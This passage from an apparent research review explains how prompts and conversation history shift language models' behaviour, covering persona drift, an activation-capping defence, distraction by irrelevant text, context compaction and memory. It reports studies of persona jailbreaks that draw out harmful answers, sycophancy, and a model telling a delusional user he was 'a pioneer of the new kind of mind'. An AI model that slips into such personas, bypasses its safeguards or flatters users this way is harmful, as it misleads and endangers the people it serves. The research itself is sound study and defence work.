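Danilov and colleagues found that emotion has a related effect. One of their features was active throughout much of the role-play and storytelling but in only 4% of the default assistant's samples. Among messages expressing stress, it was active in 23%. In some of these replies, the assistant became theatrical and added stage directions.

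A role's distance from the assistant only partly predicts how a model behaves. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. Roles farther from the assistant tended to produce more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. But an angel and a demon were about equally far away, and the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how much of the default assistant remains, so it can't show which character has replaced it or how faithfully the model is playing an assigned role.

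### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models near the assistant with a method they call activation capping. At selected layers, they replace the activation vector h with:

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length one, h·v is the current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering would move both vectors by the same amount.

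They set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of responses, which is close to the default assistant's average. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Performance stayed about the same on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose these settings based on results from the same kinds of test, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well capping works. Cutting the original success rates by 60% would still leave about a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks working.

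They also replayed several troubling conversations with capping. In one, Qwen had told a user with growing delusions about AI consciousness that the user was "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama had failed to recognise a simulated user's messages as a mental health emergency. With capping, it identified them as signs of serious distress. The user's messages were the same in each replay, so these cases don't show how a conversation would develop if the user responded to the calmer replies.

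### What remains open

The steering results are good evidence that the axis helps control whether these three models keep their identity as an AI assistant when a prompt offers them a different one. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona. They doubt that a single straight direction can represent the whole persona, and note that some of it may be in the weights without appearing in the activations. Other tests are needed to find out whether taking on a role also changes what a model does or how it represents facts.

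None of the three models was at the frontier, and none used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Only Qwen had been trained in extended reasoning, and Lu and colleagues switched its reasoning mode off. Researchers need access to a model's activations to compute the axis, so outsiders can't repeat the work on closed commercial models.

They can still test behaviour, and one study that did so complicates the finding about coding. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models text from a long, real coding session and then asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language was their favourite. A model would typically say it had no preferences after filler text of the same length, but might choose Python after the coding session. Answers were scored from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant manner,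 and 17 of the models scored at least 0.3 lower after the real session.

This doesn't directly contradict Lu and colleagues, who measured activations while models answered coding requests. A model may keep its usual manner while fixing a bug but answer a personal question differently afterwards. The coding transcript came from Claude, so most of the models were continuing another model's conversation. The scoring is also uncertain, because when Ding and colleagues extended the work to 57 sessions, the five families of AI judges gave conflicting results on whether scores rose or fell on average.

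In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added newer models to their comparison. Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points, more than any of the original models, while GPT-6 hardly changed and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. Large, recent models can still depart from their usual manner, but these scores can't show whether they do so along an Assistant Axis. Ding and colleagues also steered activations along one axis, but this didn't restore the behavioural score.

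## How context directs and distracts the model's topic

Earlier messages can keep a model on topic or distract it, largely through the same process of making words related to those messages more likely. After twenty messages about painting landscapes, a model may answer "Why is the sky blue?" with advice on cobalt pigment. The painter who sent those messages may be glad of that answer, but a parent who borrows the chat for physics homework will find it off topic.

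### Clearing up an ambiguous question

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top predictions included "love" and "football". When they put a sentence about Russia's primary language in front, the top predictions became "Spanish", "Spain" and the first part of "Castilian". The added sentence contains no facts about Argentina, but it makes the literal reading of "language" more likely.

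The sum over hidden sources describes this well. As an invented example, suppose the model gives the literal reading a probability of 20%, and "Spanish" follows 90% of the time under that reading and 1% of the time otherwise. The probability of "Spanish" is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 19%. If the sentence about Russia raises the probability of the literal reading to 95%, the probability of "Spanish" rises to about 86%.

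The same update makes other names of languages more likely, including the wrong answer "Russian", but the gain in clarity far outweighs this harm. In the other example, the model correctly and confidently completes "Greece is located on the continent of" with no context. Putting "Japan is in Asia" in front helps little, because the question was already clear, and it makes the wrong answer "Asia" more likely.

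### Words that become likelier because they appeared

The word "Asia" alone distracted the model from the question about Greece. Niu and colleagues introduced the term "contextual entrainment" for this pull of words already in the context. They tested it with facts from many subjects, placing one of four kinds of text before each question. Each example below comes before "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", where the correct answer is "orange".

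| Kind of context | Text before the question | Word that becomes likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random token | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The effect appeared with all four kinds of context in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. The words typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the context could multiply that probability by 10 to 100. Even a hundredfold increase from 1 in 10,000 gives a probability of only 1%. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia".

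Entrainment differs from induction, which needs a repeated cue. An induction head makes "Varga" more likely after a second "Captain", but the question about mangoes doesn't repeat any word that came before "Promotion". Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the difference in *The Intrusion Pathway* by removing the earlier cue while leaving the copied word in place. Copying weakened but didn't disappear. Some heads copied both with and without a cue, so the two behaviours are different but can share components.

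Next-token training plausibly favours this kind of copying, because a word that has appeared once in a document is much more likely than usual to appear again. Copying does harm only when the earlier text is irrelevant to the question.

### Whole sentences and larger models

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to whole sentences and 26 models. In one example, the prompt contains "Paris is part of France", followed by a question about which country Tokyo is in. They measured how much the context raised the probability that the model would answer with the sentence about Paris. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, log probability rose by an average of 2.02 per token, which multiplies a token's probability by about 7.5.

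Larger models are affected less by false statements in the context but more by random words. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters by measuring logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. A false statement about the subject of the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", raised the wrong answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model but only 2.30 in the largest. A random word in the context raised that word's logit by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest.

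Related statements also helped larger models more. In the smallest model, such a statement raised the wrong answer's logit by 5.71 more than the correct answer's. In the largest, the difference was about 0.55. This suggests that larger models are better at using a text's topic without adopting its answer, though they also copy stray words more. The pattern was similar in a second family, Pythia, but both families date from 2023.

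Liu and Chu's results for newer models only partly agree. Larger models were somewhat less likely to repeat a true statement or an opinion from the prompt, but slightly more likely to repeat a false statement about the question's subject. Repeating a sentence is a different measure from choosing one wrong word, so it is still unclear how model size changes the effect of false statements in the prompt.

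### The heads behind distraction

To find the heads responsible for entrainment, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B an on-off switch. They then trained the switches to favour the correct answer over the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. They identified 36 heads for questions about capital cities. Across 15 kinds of fact, the number ranged from 30 to 110, or about 3% to 11% of the total.

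On new questions about capitals, the distracting city's average rank among possible next tokens was 1,757th without context and 38th with it. Turning off the 36 heads lowered its rank to 1,290th and did little harm to the model's other abilities.

The context also raised the correct capital's logit, even with the heads turned off. These heads therefore seem to cause much of the pull towards the wrong city but little of the help that comes from establishing the topic. The two effects can be partly separated inside the network, even though the same sentence causes both.

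Later work suggests that many entrainment heads are shared across tasks, although Niu and colleagues found a different set for each kind of fact and concluded that the heads are task-specific. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, selected 80 heads in the same model for each of 19 kinds of relation, and another 80 using a mixture of relations. The mixed set shared about 33 heads with a typical single-relation set, compared with about six expected by chance. It also countered distraction about as well as the specialised sets did.

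Liu and Chu also found shared heads, which made up 2% to 4% of all heads in each of the six models. Disabling them roughly halved sentence-level entrainment. Accuracy rose from 61% to 65% on questions with a distracting sentence and fell by about two points on questions without one. The small gain suggests that copying is only part of the problem.

*The Intrusion Pathway* reports that irrelevant text can also weaken a model's support for the correct answer. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin". Raising the logit of "Computers" would make "Berlin" less probable, but would leave the logit of "Berlin" unchanged. Kukreja and colleagues traced some of the loss to what they call intrusion heads, which shift part of their attention from the question to the irrelevant text and then contribute less support for the answer.

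A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so any weight on new tokens reduces the total left for the others. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 gave "pirate" 79% of the weight. Adding one irrelevant token with a score of 1 reduces that to 61%, although the score for "pirate" is still 2.

None of the 20 strongest intrusion heads was among the entrainment heads used for comparison. In four base models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, Kukreja and colleagues stopped around ten intrusion heads, about 1% of the total, from attending to the added context at the point where the model produces its answer. This recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distraction on four tasks, including maths problems and questions about medical research. The method mostly preserved the benefit of helpful context, but it requires someone to specify which part of the prompt is context.

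### Semantic leakage

A word can also influence a reply without appearing in it. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o wrote "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this semantic leakage, meaning that the reply is more closely related to a word in the prompt than one would expect from natural text. Other examples include a koala lover whose favourite food is eucalyptus leaves, and a blue pan that leads to a recipe for blueberry pancakes. Idioms can have this effect too, as when a woman who "got cold feet" before speaking stays at home the next day with a hurt ankle.

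Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 such prompts and paired each with a version that lacked the suggestive word. They checked which reply was closer in meaning to that word. Without leakage, each reply should be closer about half the time. In 13 GPT and Llama models, the reply to the suggestive prompt was closer in 61% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model and the automatic measure of similarity. Two human judges, who didn't know the purpose of the test, put the figure at 67% for Llama 3 70B Instruct.

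These percentages differ from the share of replies that leak. If half the replies leaked and the other half split evenly by chance, the score would be 75%. The prompts came from people looking for strong associations, so everyday requests probably produce less leakage.

This may not all be a mistake. In a coherent story, a sentence about liking yellow is usually there for a reason, so a good predictor would predict a next sentence that uses it. That assumption fails when a user mentions the colour of a pan in passing. The instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base versions. Gonen and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward replies that seem specific and informative, but they didn't test this.

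Irrelevant text can also affect the opinions a model expresses. D’Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, put the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each statement of the Political Compass Test, which scores economic and social views from −10 to 10. They repeated the test with 40 combinations of wording. Paragraphs about a table, a bottle and a cup each moved the average economic score about one point to the right, and a paragraph about Donald Trump moved it by 5.25 points.

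In some replies, the model took on the role of the object. It began one by explaining that a sink has no personal beliefs about morality. The main results come from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had altered to stop it refusing questions. Objects had little effect on Mistral 7B. The study is good evidence that an irrelevant paragraph can change a small model's stated opinions, but not that paragraphs about furniture generally shift models' opinions to the political right.

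### How often the answer changes

A large rise in a word's probability often doesn't change the model's answer. In Niu and colleagues' test on capitals, the correct city ranked first on average both with and without the distracting context. In other tests, the answers do change. Across the six models that Liu and Chu studied most closely, average accuracy fell from 74% without context to 56% after a true statement about something else. Post-training reduced the drop for Llama 3.1 8B, from 79% to 45% in the base version but only from 79% to 73% in the instruction-tuned version.

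The six models averaged 47% after a false statement about the question's subject, such as "Tokyo is part of France". That figure reflects both distraction and the models accepting what the prompt asserts, and users sometimes want them to accept it.

Survey answers also changed after the model saw an opinion on another question. Liu and Chu tested this with topics such as the importance of family. When a model's usual answer was supportive, it remained so 82% of the time after a supportive opinion and 73% of the time after an opposing one. Opposing answers were less stable, staying the same 55% of the time after a supportive opinion and 64% of the time after an opposing one. The method for classifying answers was crude, because it compared each one with only two sample statements.

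Irrelevant information misleads some models far more often than others. *DERELAB* (2026) tests how models revise their conclusions when they receive new information. On its easier problems, irrelevant updates led Llama 3.1 8B to wrongly change its answer 36.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.9% for GPT-5.1.

Average accuracy can hide many of these changes. If irrelevant text lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 50% on one question and raises it from 50% to 90% on another, the average stays at 70% even though accuracy on each question has changed by 40 points. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested for such hidden changes by putting 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before benchmark questions. They asked each question 20 times with this kind of text and 20 times without, then subtracted the changes that chance alone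 would produce.

The table gives their results, in percentage points, for five models with reasoning mode off on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Average change per question, in either direction | Average fall in the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
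| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models tested without reasoning, but even it became noticeably less reliable on some questions. There was almost no correlation between models in which questions were affected, so a developer can't use one model's failures to predict another's. As few as ten tokens of made-up words had a measurable effect. These words share little with the questions or answers, so copying is an unlikely explanation.

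Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly before answering removed much of the instability, though more reasoning did not remove the rest. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that when distracting text was present, accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. The two results may be compatible, because meaningless words give a model little to reason about, whereas many of the distractors in *Lost in the Noise* looked relevant to the question. Harder questions may also cause both longer reasoning and more errors.

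Lee and colleagues combined scores from 11 tests of retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.8 without distractors, 70.8 with unrelated documents, 62.5 after an unrelated chat, and 48.0 with text written to resemble the question but not help answer it. Their average gives extra weight to a model's worst results, so a sharp fall on a few tests lowers it considerably. Distractors that resemble the question were the most damaging for most of the models they tested.

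Irrelevant material doesn't always cause such losses. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open models solved short logic problems reliably with 32 irrelevant rules in the prompt, and some with 128. Training can also reduce the losses. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents cut a base model's scores on factual questions by 30% to 40%. After its developers trained it on questions accompanied by irrelevant text, the loss was 10%.

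## How long the effects last within a conversation

A prompted persona may not last, which is one reason to call it superficial. The text that created it can stop affecting the replies when later text outweighs it, when the software drops it from the context, or when the user starts a new session. In the first case, the model can still read the instruction, so a reminder may be enough to restore its effect. In the other two, the effect survives only if some other text conveys the persona.

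### How assigned roles fade

A 200-token system prompt makes up half of a 400-token context but only 0.5% of a 40,000-token one. An attention head that weighted every token equally would give the system prompt those same shares of its attention, but real heads weight tokens unequally. Suppose a head scores each system-prompt token 4 points higher than every other token. After the exponential, each system-prompt token gets about 55 times as much weight as each token outside the prompt, so the system prompt receives 98% of the attention in the short context and 22% in the long one. Its share of the attention is larger than its share of the tokens in both contexts, but it still falls as the conversation grows.

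In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to roles over more than 100 rounds of conversation. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut.

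The characters faded in both kinds of dialogue, and faster when the user asked for help with tasks. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's traits and towards the answers the same model gave with no persona. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's replies from the default assistant's had fallen by 41%. Larger models kept more of the character, but even the largest lost some of it.

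The description of the character stayed in the context throughout, so context limits caused none of this. The longest dialogues had 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, and every model could read at least 131,000. The dialogues were also longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, so most users will never reach the lengths at the end of these curves.

The default assistant replaced the characters, and its caution returned. Playing Lestat, Gemma 3 27B at first answered a question about how to hurt someone, but it refused the same question after 102 rounds. The same change would be unwelcome to a developer who wanted a tutor that only asks questions, because the default assistant would start giving the answers.

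### The attention-decay explanation

The usual explanation for this fading, attention decay, comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, and used simple programs to check whether one copy still followed its prompt. For "Always reply in French", for example, the program was a language detector. Compliance fell significantly within eight rounds. That copy also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the other copy's messages.

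They then tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt in the smaller Llama 2 7B. In the attention head they plotted, this share stayed almost flat while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Dilution alone would have reduced it a little with every new token. They suggest that a model's own words stay close, in activation space, to the text it is continuing, while another speaker's words point in new directions. They proved a version of this for a simplified transformer.

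Li and colleagues presented attention decay as a hypothesis because they had only seen attention to the system prompt and obedience to it decline together. To test it, they raised the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model obeyed its system prompt better but lost some accuracy on a test of general knowledge. So attention to the system prompt affects obedience. But extra attention could strengthen an instruction even if something else had weakened it, so the test doesn't show how much of the original drift attention decay caused.

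### Does drift level off?

If the system prompt's share of attention keeps shrinking, drift might be expected to keep growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a level instead. In one of their tasks, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone while the user pressed it to be more conversational. In the other, it played a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. At each turn they measured D, the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which had the same conversation and the original goal in its context. They fitted the change from turn to turn with a line:

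D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

If b is negative, large divergences tend to shrink, and the average change is zero when the divergence D equals −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so −a/b is about 14.8.

Because b is so close to −1, the fit doesn't show that anything pulls the model back. If b is exactly −1, adding D(t) to both sides gives D(t+1) = a, plus noise, so the next turn's divergence doesn't depend on the current one. Readings that varied randomly around a fixed average would give the same slope. The experiments do show that divergence didn't climb steadily, but the runs lasted only about ten turns and wouldn't reveal any drift that GPT-4.1 shared.

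Reminders of the goal had mixed results. In the customer task, they lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, and another model rated the replies higher. The fitted level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7, for the 70B model.

A persona can fade and then level off, because a model that has fully returned to its default has no more of the persona to lose. How soon the change levels off seems to depend on what is changing. In their 57 coding sessions, Ding and colleagues measured departures from the default assistant's usual manner. The shift was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and shrank slightly afterwards, a pattern that attention decay alone doesn't predict.

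### Why style matching doesn't fade too

Models follow an assigned role less closely as a conversation goes on, but ChatGPT's matching of its users' wording did not consistently rise or fall. This is probably because the developer states the role once, at the start, and each exchange pushes it further back, while a user who types short messages without capitals provides a new sample of that style right before each reply.

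Several of the results above fit this explanation. Models stayed in character longer when the user kept interviewing the character, and the gap between the two kinds of dialogue remained after Luz de Araujo and colleagues adjusted for the number of tokens. As the Llama 2 model gradually stopped following the instruction in its own system prompt, it began following one that its partner's messages kept illustrating. A model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the latest message.

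Comparing interviews with tasks isn't a clean test, because they differ in other ways. A model playing a vampire can hardly describe the vampire's childhood without staying in character, but a shortbread recipe is much the same in any role. The model's own replies are also cues. On the Bayesian account, a plain recipe is evidence that the default assistant is speaking, which makes another plain reply more likely. The fading of a role could therefore reinforce itself, though this is a conjecture.

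### Repeating the role

If the effect depends on fresh cues, repeating the role should slow the fading. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, all four models rated the latest stretch of conversation for 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

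The table shows the average scores at the first and last checkpoints. Interventions could not affect the scores before the third checkpoint, so the final column compares how fast scores fell from the second checkpoint onwards.

| What the model received | First score | Last score | Cut in the modelled rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
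| Short reminder, when drift was detected | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona again, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona again, when drift was detected | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviours, when drift was detected | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The short reminder told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt. A separate model wrote the behaviour-specific instruction by comparing the latest ratings with those from the first checkpoint and describing in two to four sentences what to correct, such as too little restlessness. Intervening only after drift was detected worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule.

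The software removed each of these messages after a single reply, and each message's effect was short-lived. On the fixed schedule, average scores changed by no more than about a point over intervals that included a reminder or a repeated persona, and fell by about five points over intervals that didn't. Some of that contrast comes from the steep fall at the start, before any intervention, but it is still consistent with the extra text helping mainly while it was in the context.

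The 87% may be inflated because the same 18 items produced both the instruction and the score, so the method may have taught the model to display whatever the judges were counting. The instruction also came with information about the recent conversation and the ratings that the other conditions lacked. Some of the fall in every condition may have a cause other than fading. The judges saw only the latest four turns, and a student who has already talked about losing homework has fewer symptoms left to mention.

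New text can also restore the default assistant persona. After a long coding session, Ding and colleagues inserted one exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI without preferences and showed it how to answer a request with a single command. Almost every model they measured returned to its usual manner. In separate tests of output format, an exchange with the same structure but no mention of a persona worked equally well, so a recent example of a brief, orderly reply may matter more than the reminder's wording.

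### When both speakers are models

When two models talk to each other, each one's output prompts the other, and no human introduces anything new. The best-known result is what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor in Claude Opus 4. More than 90% of conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to little more than symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied slightly more warmly than the other had, and the increases compounded.

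*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, by Ko and Geiping, looks for such end states more widely. They define an attractor as a stable set of behaviours that a model's conversations settle into, whatever the topic. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial subjects and converted each reply into a vector that represents its meaning. When models debated copies of themselves, the debates all started in the same region of the vector space, but each model's debates ended in a different region. This also happened when neither copy had a side to argue.

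Pairing different models usually made their replies more similar. On average, their final replies were 24% closer than when each model debated itself. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model had moved by placing its final reply on a scale from 0, its own usual endpoint, to 1, its partner's usual endpoint. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, to an average of 0.67, and Claude Haiku moved least, to 0.27. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku tends to, while GPT-4o mini's partners became more flattering.

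"Attractor" may be too strong a word for some of this. Similar endpoints could reflect each model's default way of arguing, which takes a few turns to show. A conversation that returned to the same endpoint after someone disturbed it would be better evidence. Much of the movement in mixed pairs was also in directions unrelated to the partner's endpoint.

Some drift in conversations between models comes from confusion about who said what. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, studied "echoing", in which one model gradually mirrors its partner. They stored each conversation under neutral speaker names, then relabelled it for each model so that its own lines appeared as "self" and the other's as "partner". With only the labels changed, personas drifted less and human reviewers found no echoing.

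### When the text drops out of the context

In February 2026, a software fault removed an agent's persona description from the context but left the conversation in place. The agent, called Paul and running on Claude Opus 4.5, had its description in the system prompt only on the first turn of each session. After several scheduled "heartbeat" messages, which prompted it to check for things to do, it began to refer to Paul as somebody else and told its user that it couldn't message them on Discord, where they were talking. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) first suspected that the repetitive messages had gradually weakened the persona.

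Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately. None of the 20 sessions with the description present on every turn failed, while 37 of the 40 without it did. A single heartbeat was enough to cause the failure, and fifteen made it no more likely, which is evidence against gradual outweighing as the cause here. Restoring the description brought Paul back in all 25 sessions that tested this.

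Other text could sometimes maintain the persona. When the last exchange before the description vanished was with a human and full of references to Paul, the agent stayed in character in all 20 sessions. But sounding normal did not reliably show that an agent still had the persona. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered whom he was talking to, only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the description. He revised the scoring after the coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar gap. All the sessions used one model and one kind of software, so the numbers may not apply to others.

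Software also removes text on purpose. When an agent's context gets long, most systems use compaction: a model summarises the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agents often compact their context well before it is full, because accuracy falls with length even when all the relevant information is present.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes such a summary as a prediction of what the rest of the session will need. Summaries often leave out rules that are still needed. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding agents a task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real users' sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times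 as often as descriptions of what to build. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each summary builds on the one before, so a later summary can't recover what an earlier one lost.

How long an instruction lasts therefore depends partly on where it is written. The three rules were in the user's first message, which the summary replaced. The software kept the system prompt and placed it before the summary, so rules written there would have remained.

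A change in a model's manner can survive compaction even when rules don't. Across 169 compactions, Ding and colleagues found that drift changed by an average of only −0.03 on their scale from 0 to 3. Text from unrelated coding sessions had shifted the models' manner about as much as the real history did, so a summary may have the same effect if it keeps only the general character of the work.

### After the session closes

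A new session normally starts with the system prompt and nothing from earlier conversations, though people often expect the chatbot to remember those conversations. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes one user who asked a chatbot to repeat a system message from an earlier conversation, and another who wanted to finish code "that you and i were working on earlier". The chatbot didn't always correct them, and once it offered to continue the conversation.

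Memory features make this expectation partly true by putting old text into the new context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical cycle in which the software summarises the conversation at the end of a session and updates a profile of the user. It adds both to the system prompt at the start of the next session. The prompt might then include the details that the user is Alice, a senior engineer, and that she and the model fixed a synchronisation problem last time. Another method searches old chats for relevant passages. The prompt template in *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) places these under the heading "Historical Chats", just above the user's new message.

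The notes can accumulate over many sessions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect people over time, a model wrote a summary after each conversation and merged it with the previous summary. The model was told to include details as specific as "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue". A remark from the first session could influence a reply many sessions later, after several rewrites of the summary.

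A memory feature can also make a temporary influence last across sessions. Suppose a user types "why sky blue" and gets a short answer because the message was short. If the software then records that this user prefers concise answers, the next session starts with an explicit instruction to be concise, and even a long, formal question may get a brief reply. The weights are the same in both sessions, so deleting the note ends the effect, which wouldn't be true of a habit learned in training.

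## Whether prompted changes go deeper than wording

A prompt's effect can end with the conversation and still change more than the model's wording. A model given an agreeable persona may only describe itself as agreeable, or it may also give in to users more often. The change could also spread to subjects the prompt never mentions, or affect the activations that distinguish true statements from false ones.

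### Self-descriptions and conduct

Han and colleagues provide the main evidence that personas change only how a model talks. They tested 12 instruction-tuned models, from Qwen 2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o. To measure sycophancy, they had each model answer a moral dilemma, asked again with a user's opposing opinion before the question, and counted how often the model switched to the user's side.

They then used logistic regression to test how well each score predicted whether the prompt had contained the agreeable persona. Each coefficient is the change in log odds per standard deviation of the score. The coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of the persona by about 52. For sycophancy it was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67).

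The sycophancy result depended somewhat on how the researchers wrote the persona. Across three methods, the coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and the effect was sometimes statistically significant. Even a coefficient of 0.32 multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. A second persona, high in self-control, raised the model's self-reported self-regulation but had no detectable effect on its risk-taking in a card game, where it decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry penalties.

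*ActTraitBench* (2026) found a similar gap by measuring how closely models matched the persona in their prompt. In 12 of 14 models, the decisions matched the persona less closely than the self-reports did, though the prompt may still have changed the decisions.

Agreeableness may be too broad a trait to predict sycophancy. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that even in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. They replaced the personality questionnaire with questions about the task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. They gave 11 models these questions and then the task in the same conversation, under many settings.

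This time self-reports did predict behavior. Across runs of the same model, using one questionnaire measure per task, the average correlation between self-report and behavior was 0.67 for a test of honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. Across all the measures, the average was 0.40, within the usual range for correlations between people's intentions and actions. Broad personality scores predicted almost nothing on the same three tasks. On a test of implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, so runs in which a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to contain more stereotyped answers.

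The link between self-reports and sycophancy weakened sharply when the task moved to a new conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had worked as a prompt, because a model that has just evaluated a policy tends to adopt it. Implicit bias stayed almost the same between conversations, which they attribute to training. Persona prompts made self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't make behavior match them. Results also varied widely between models. When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

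A persona can change a model's behavior much more when the prompt ties that persona to a particular request. In jailbreak tests by Lu and colleagues, a suitable persona made models far more likely to answer harmful questions.

### Arguments about the question itself

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested models without personas. They recorded a model's position on a question, gave it a task such as debating or reading, and then asked the question again. In the debates, two models from different developers argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or a borderline safety request for ten rounds. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words of a political work, such as Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* or Marx's *Capital*, before answering questions on 51 political topics.

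The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | Stated position, after debate | Behaviour, after debate | Stated position, after reading | Behaviour, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

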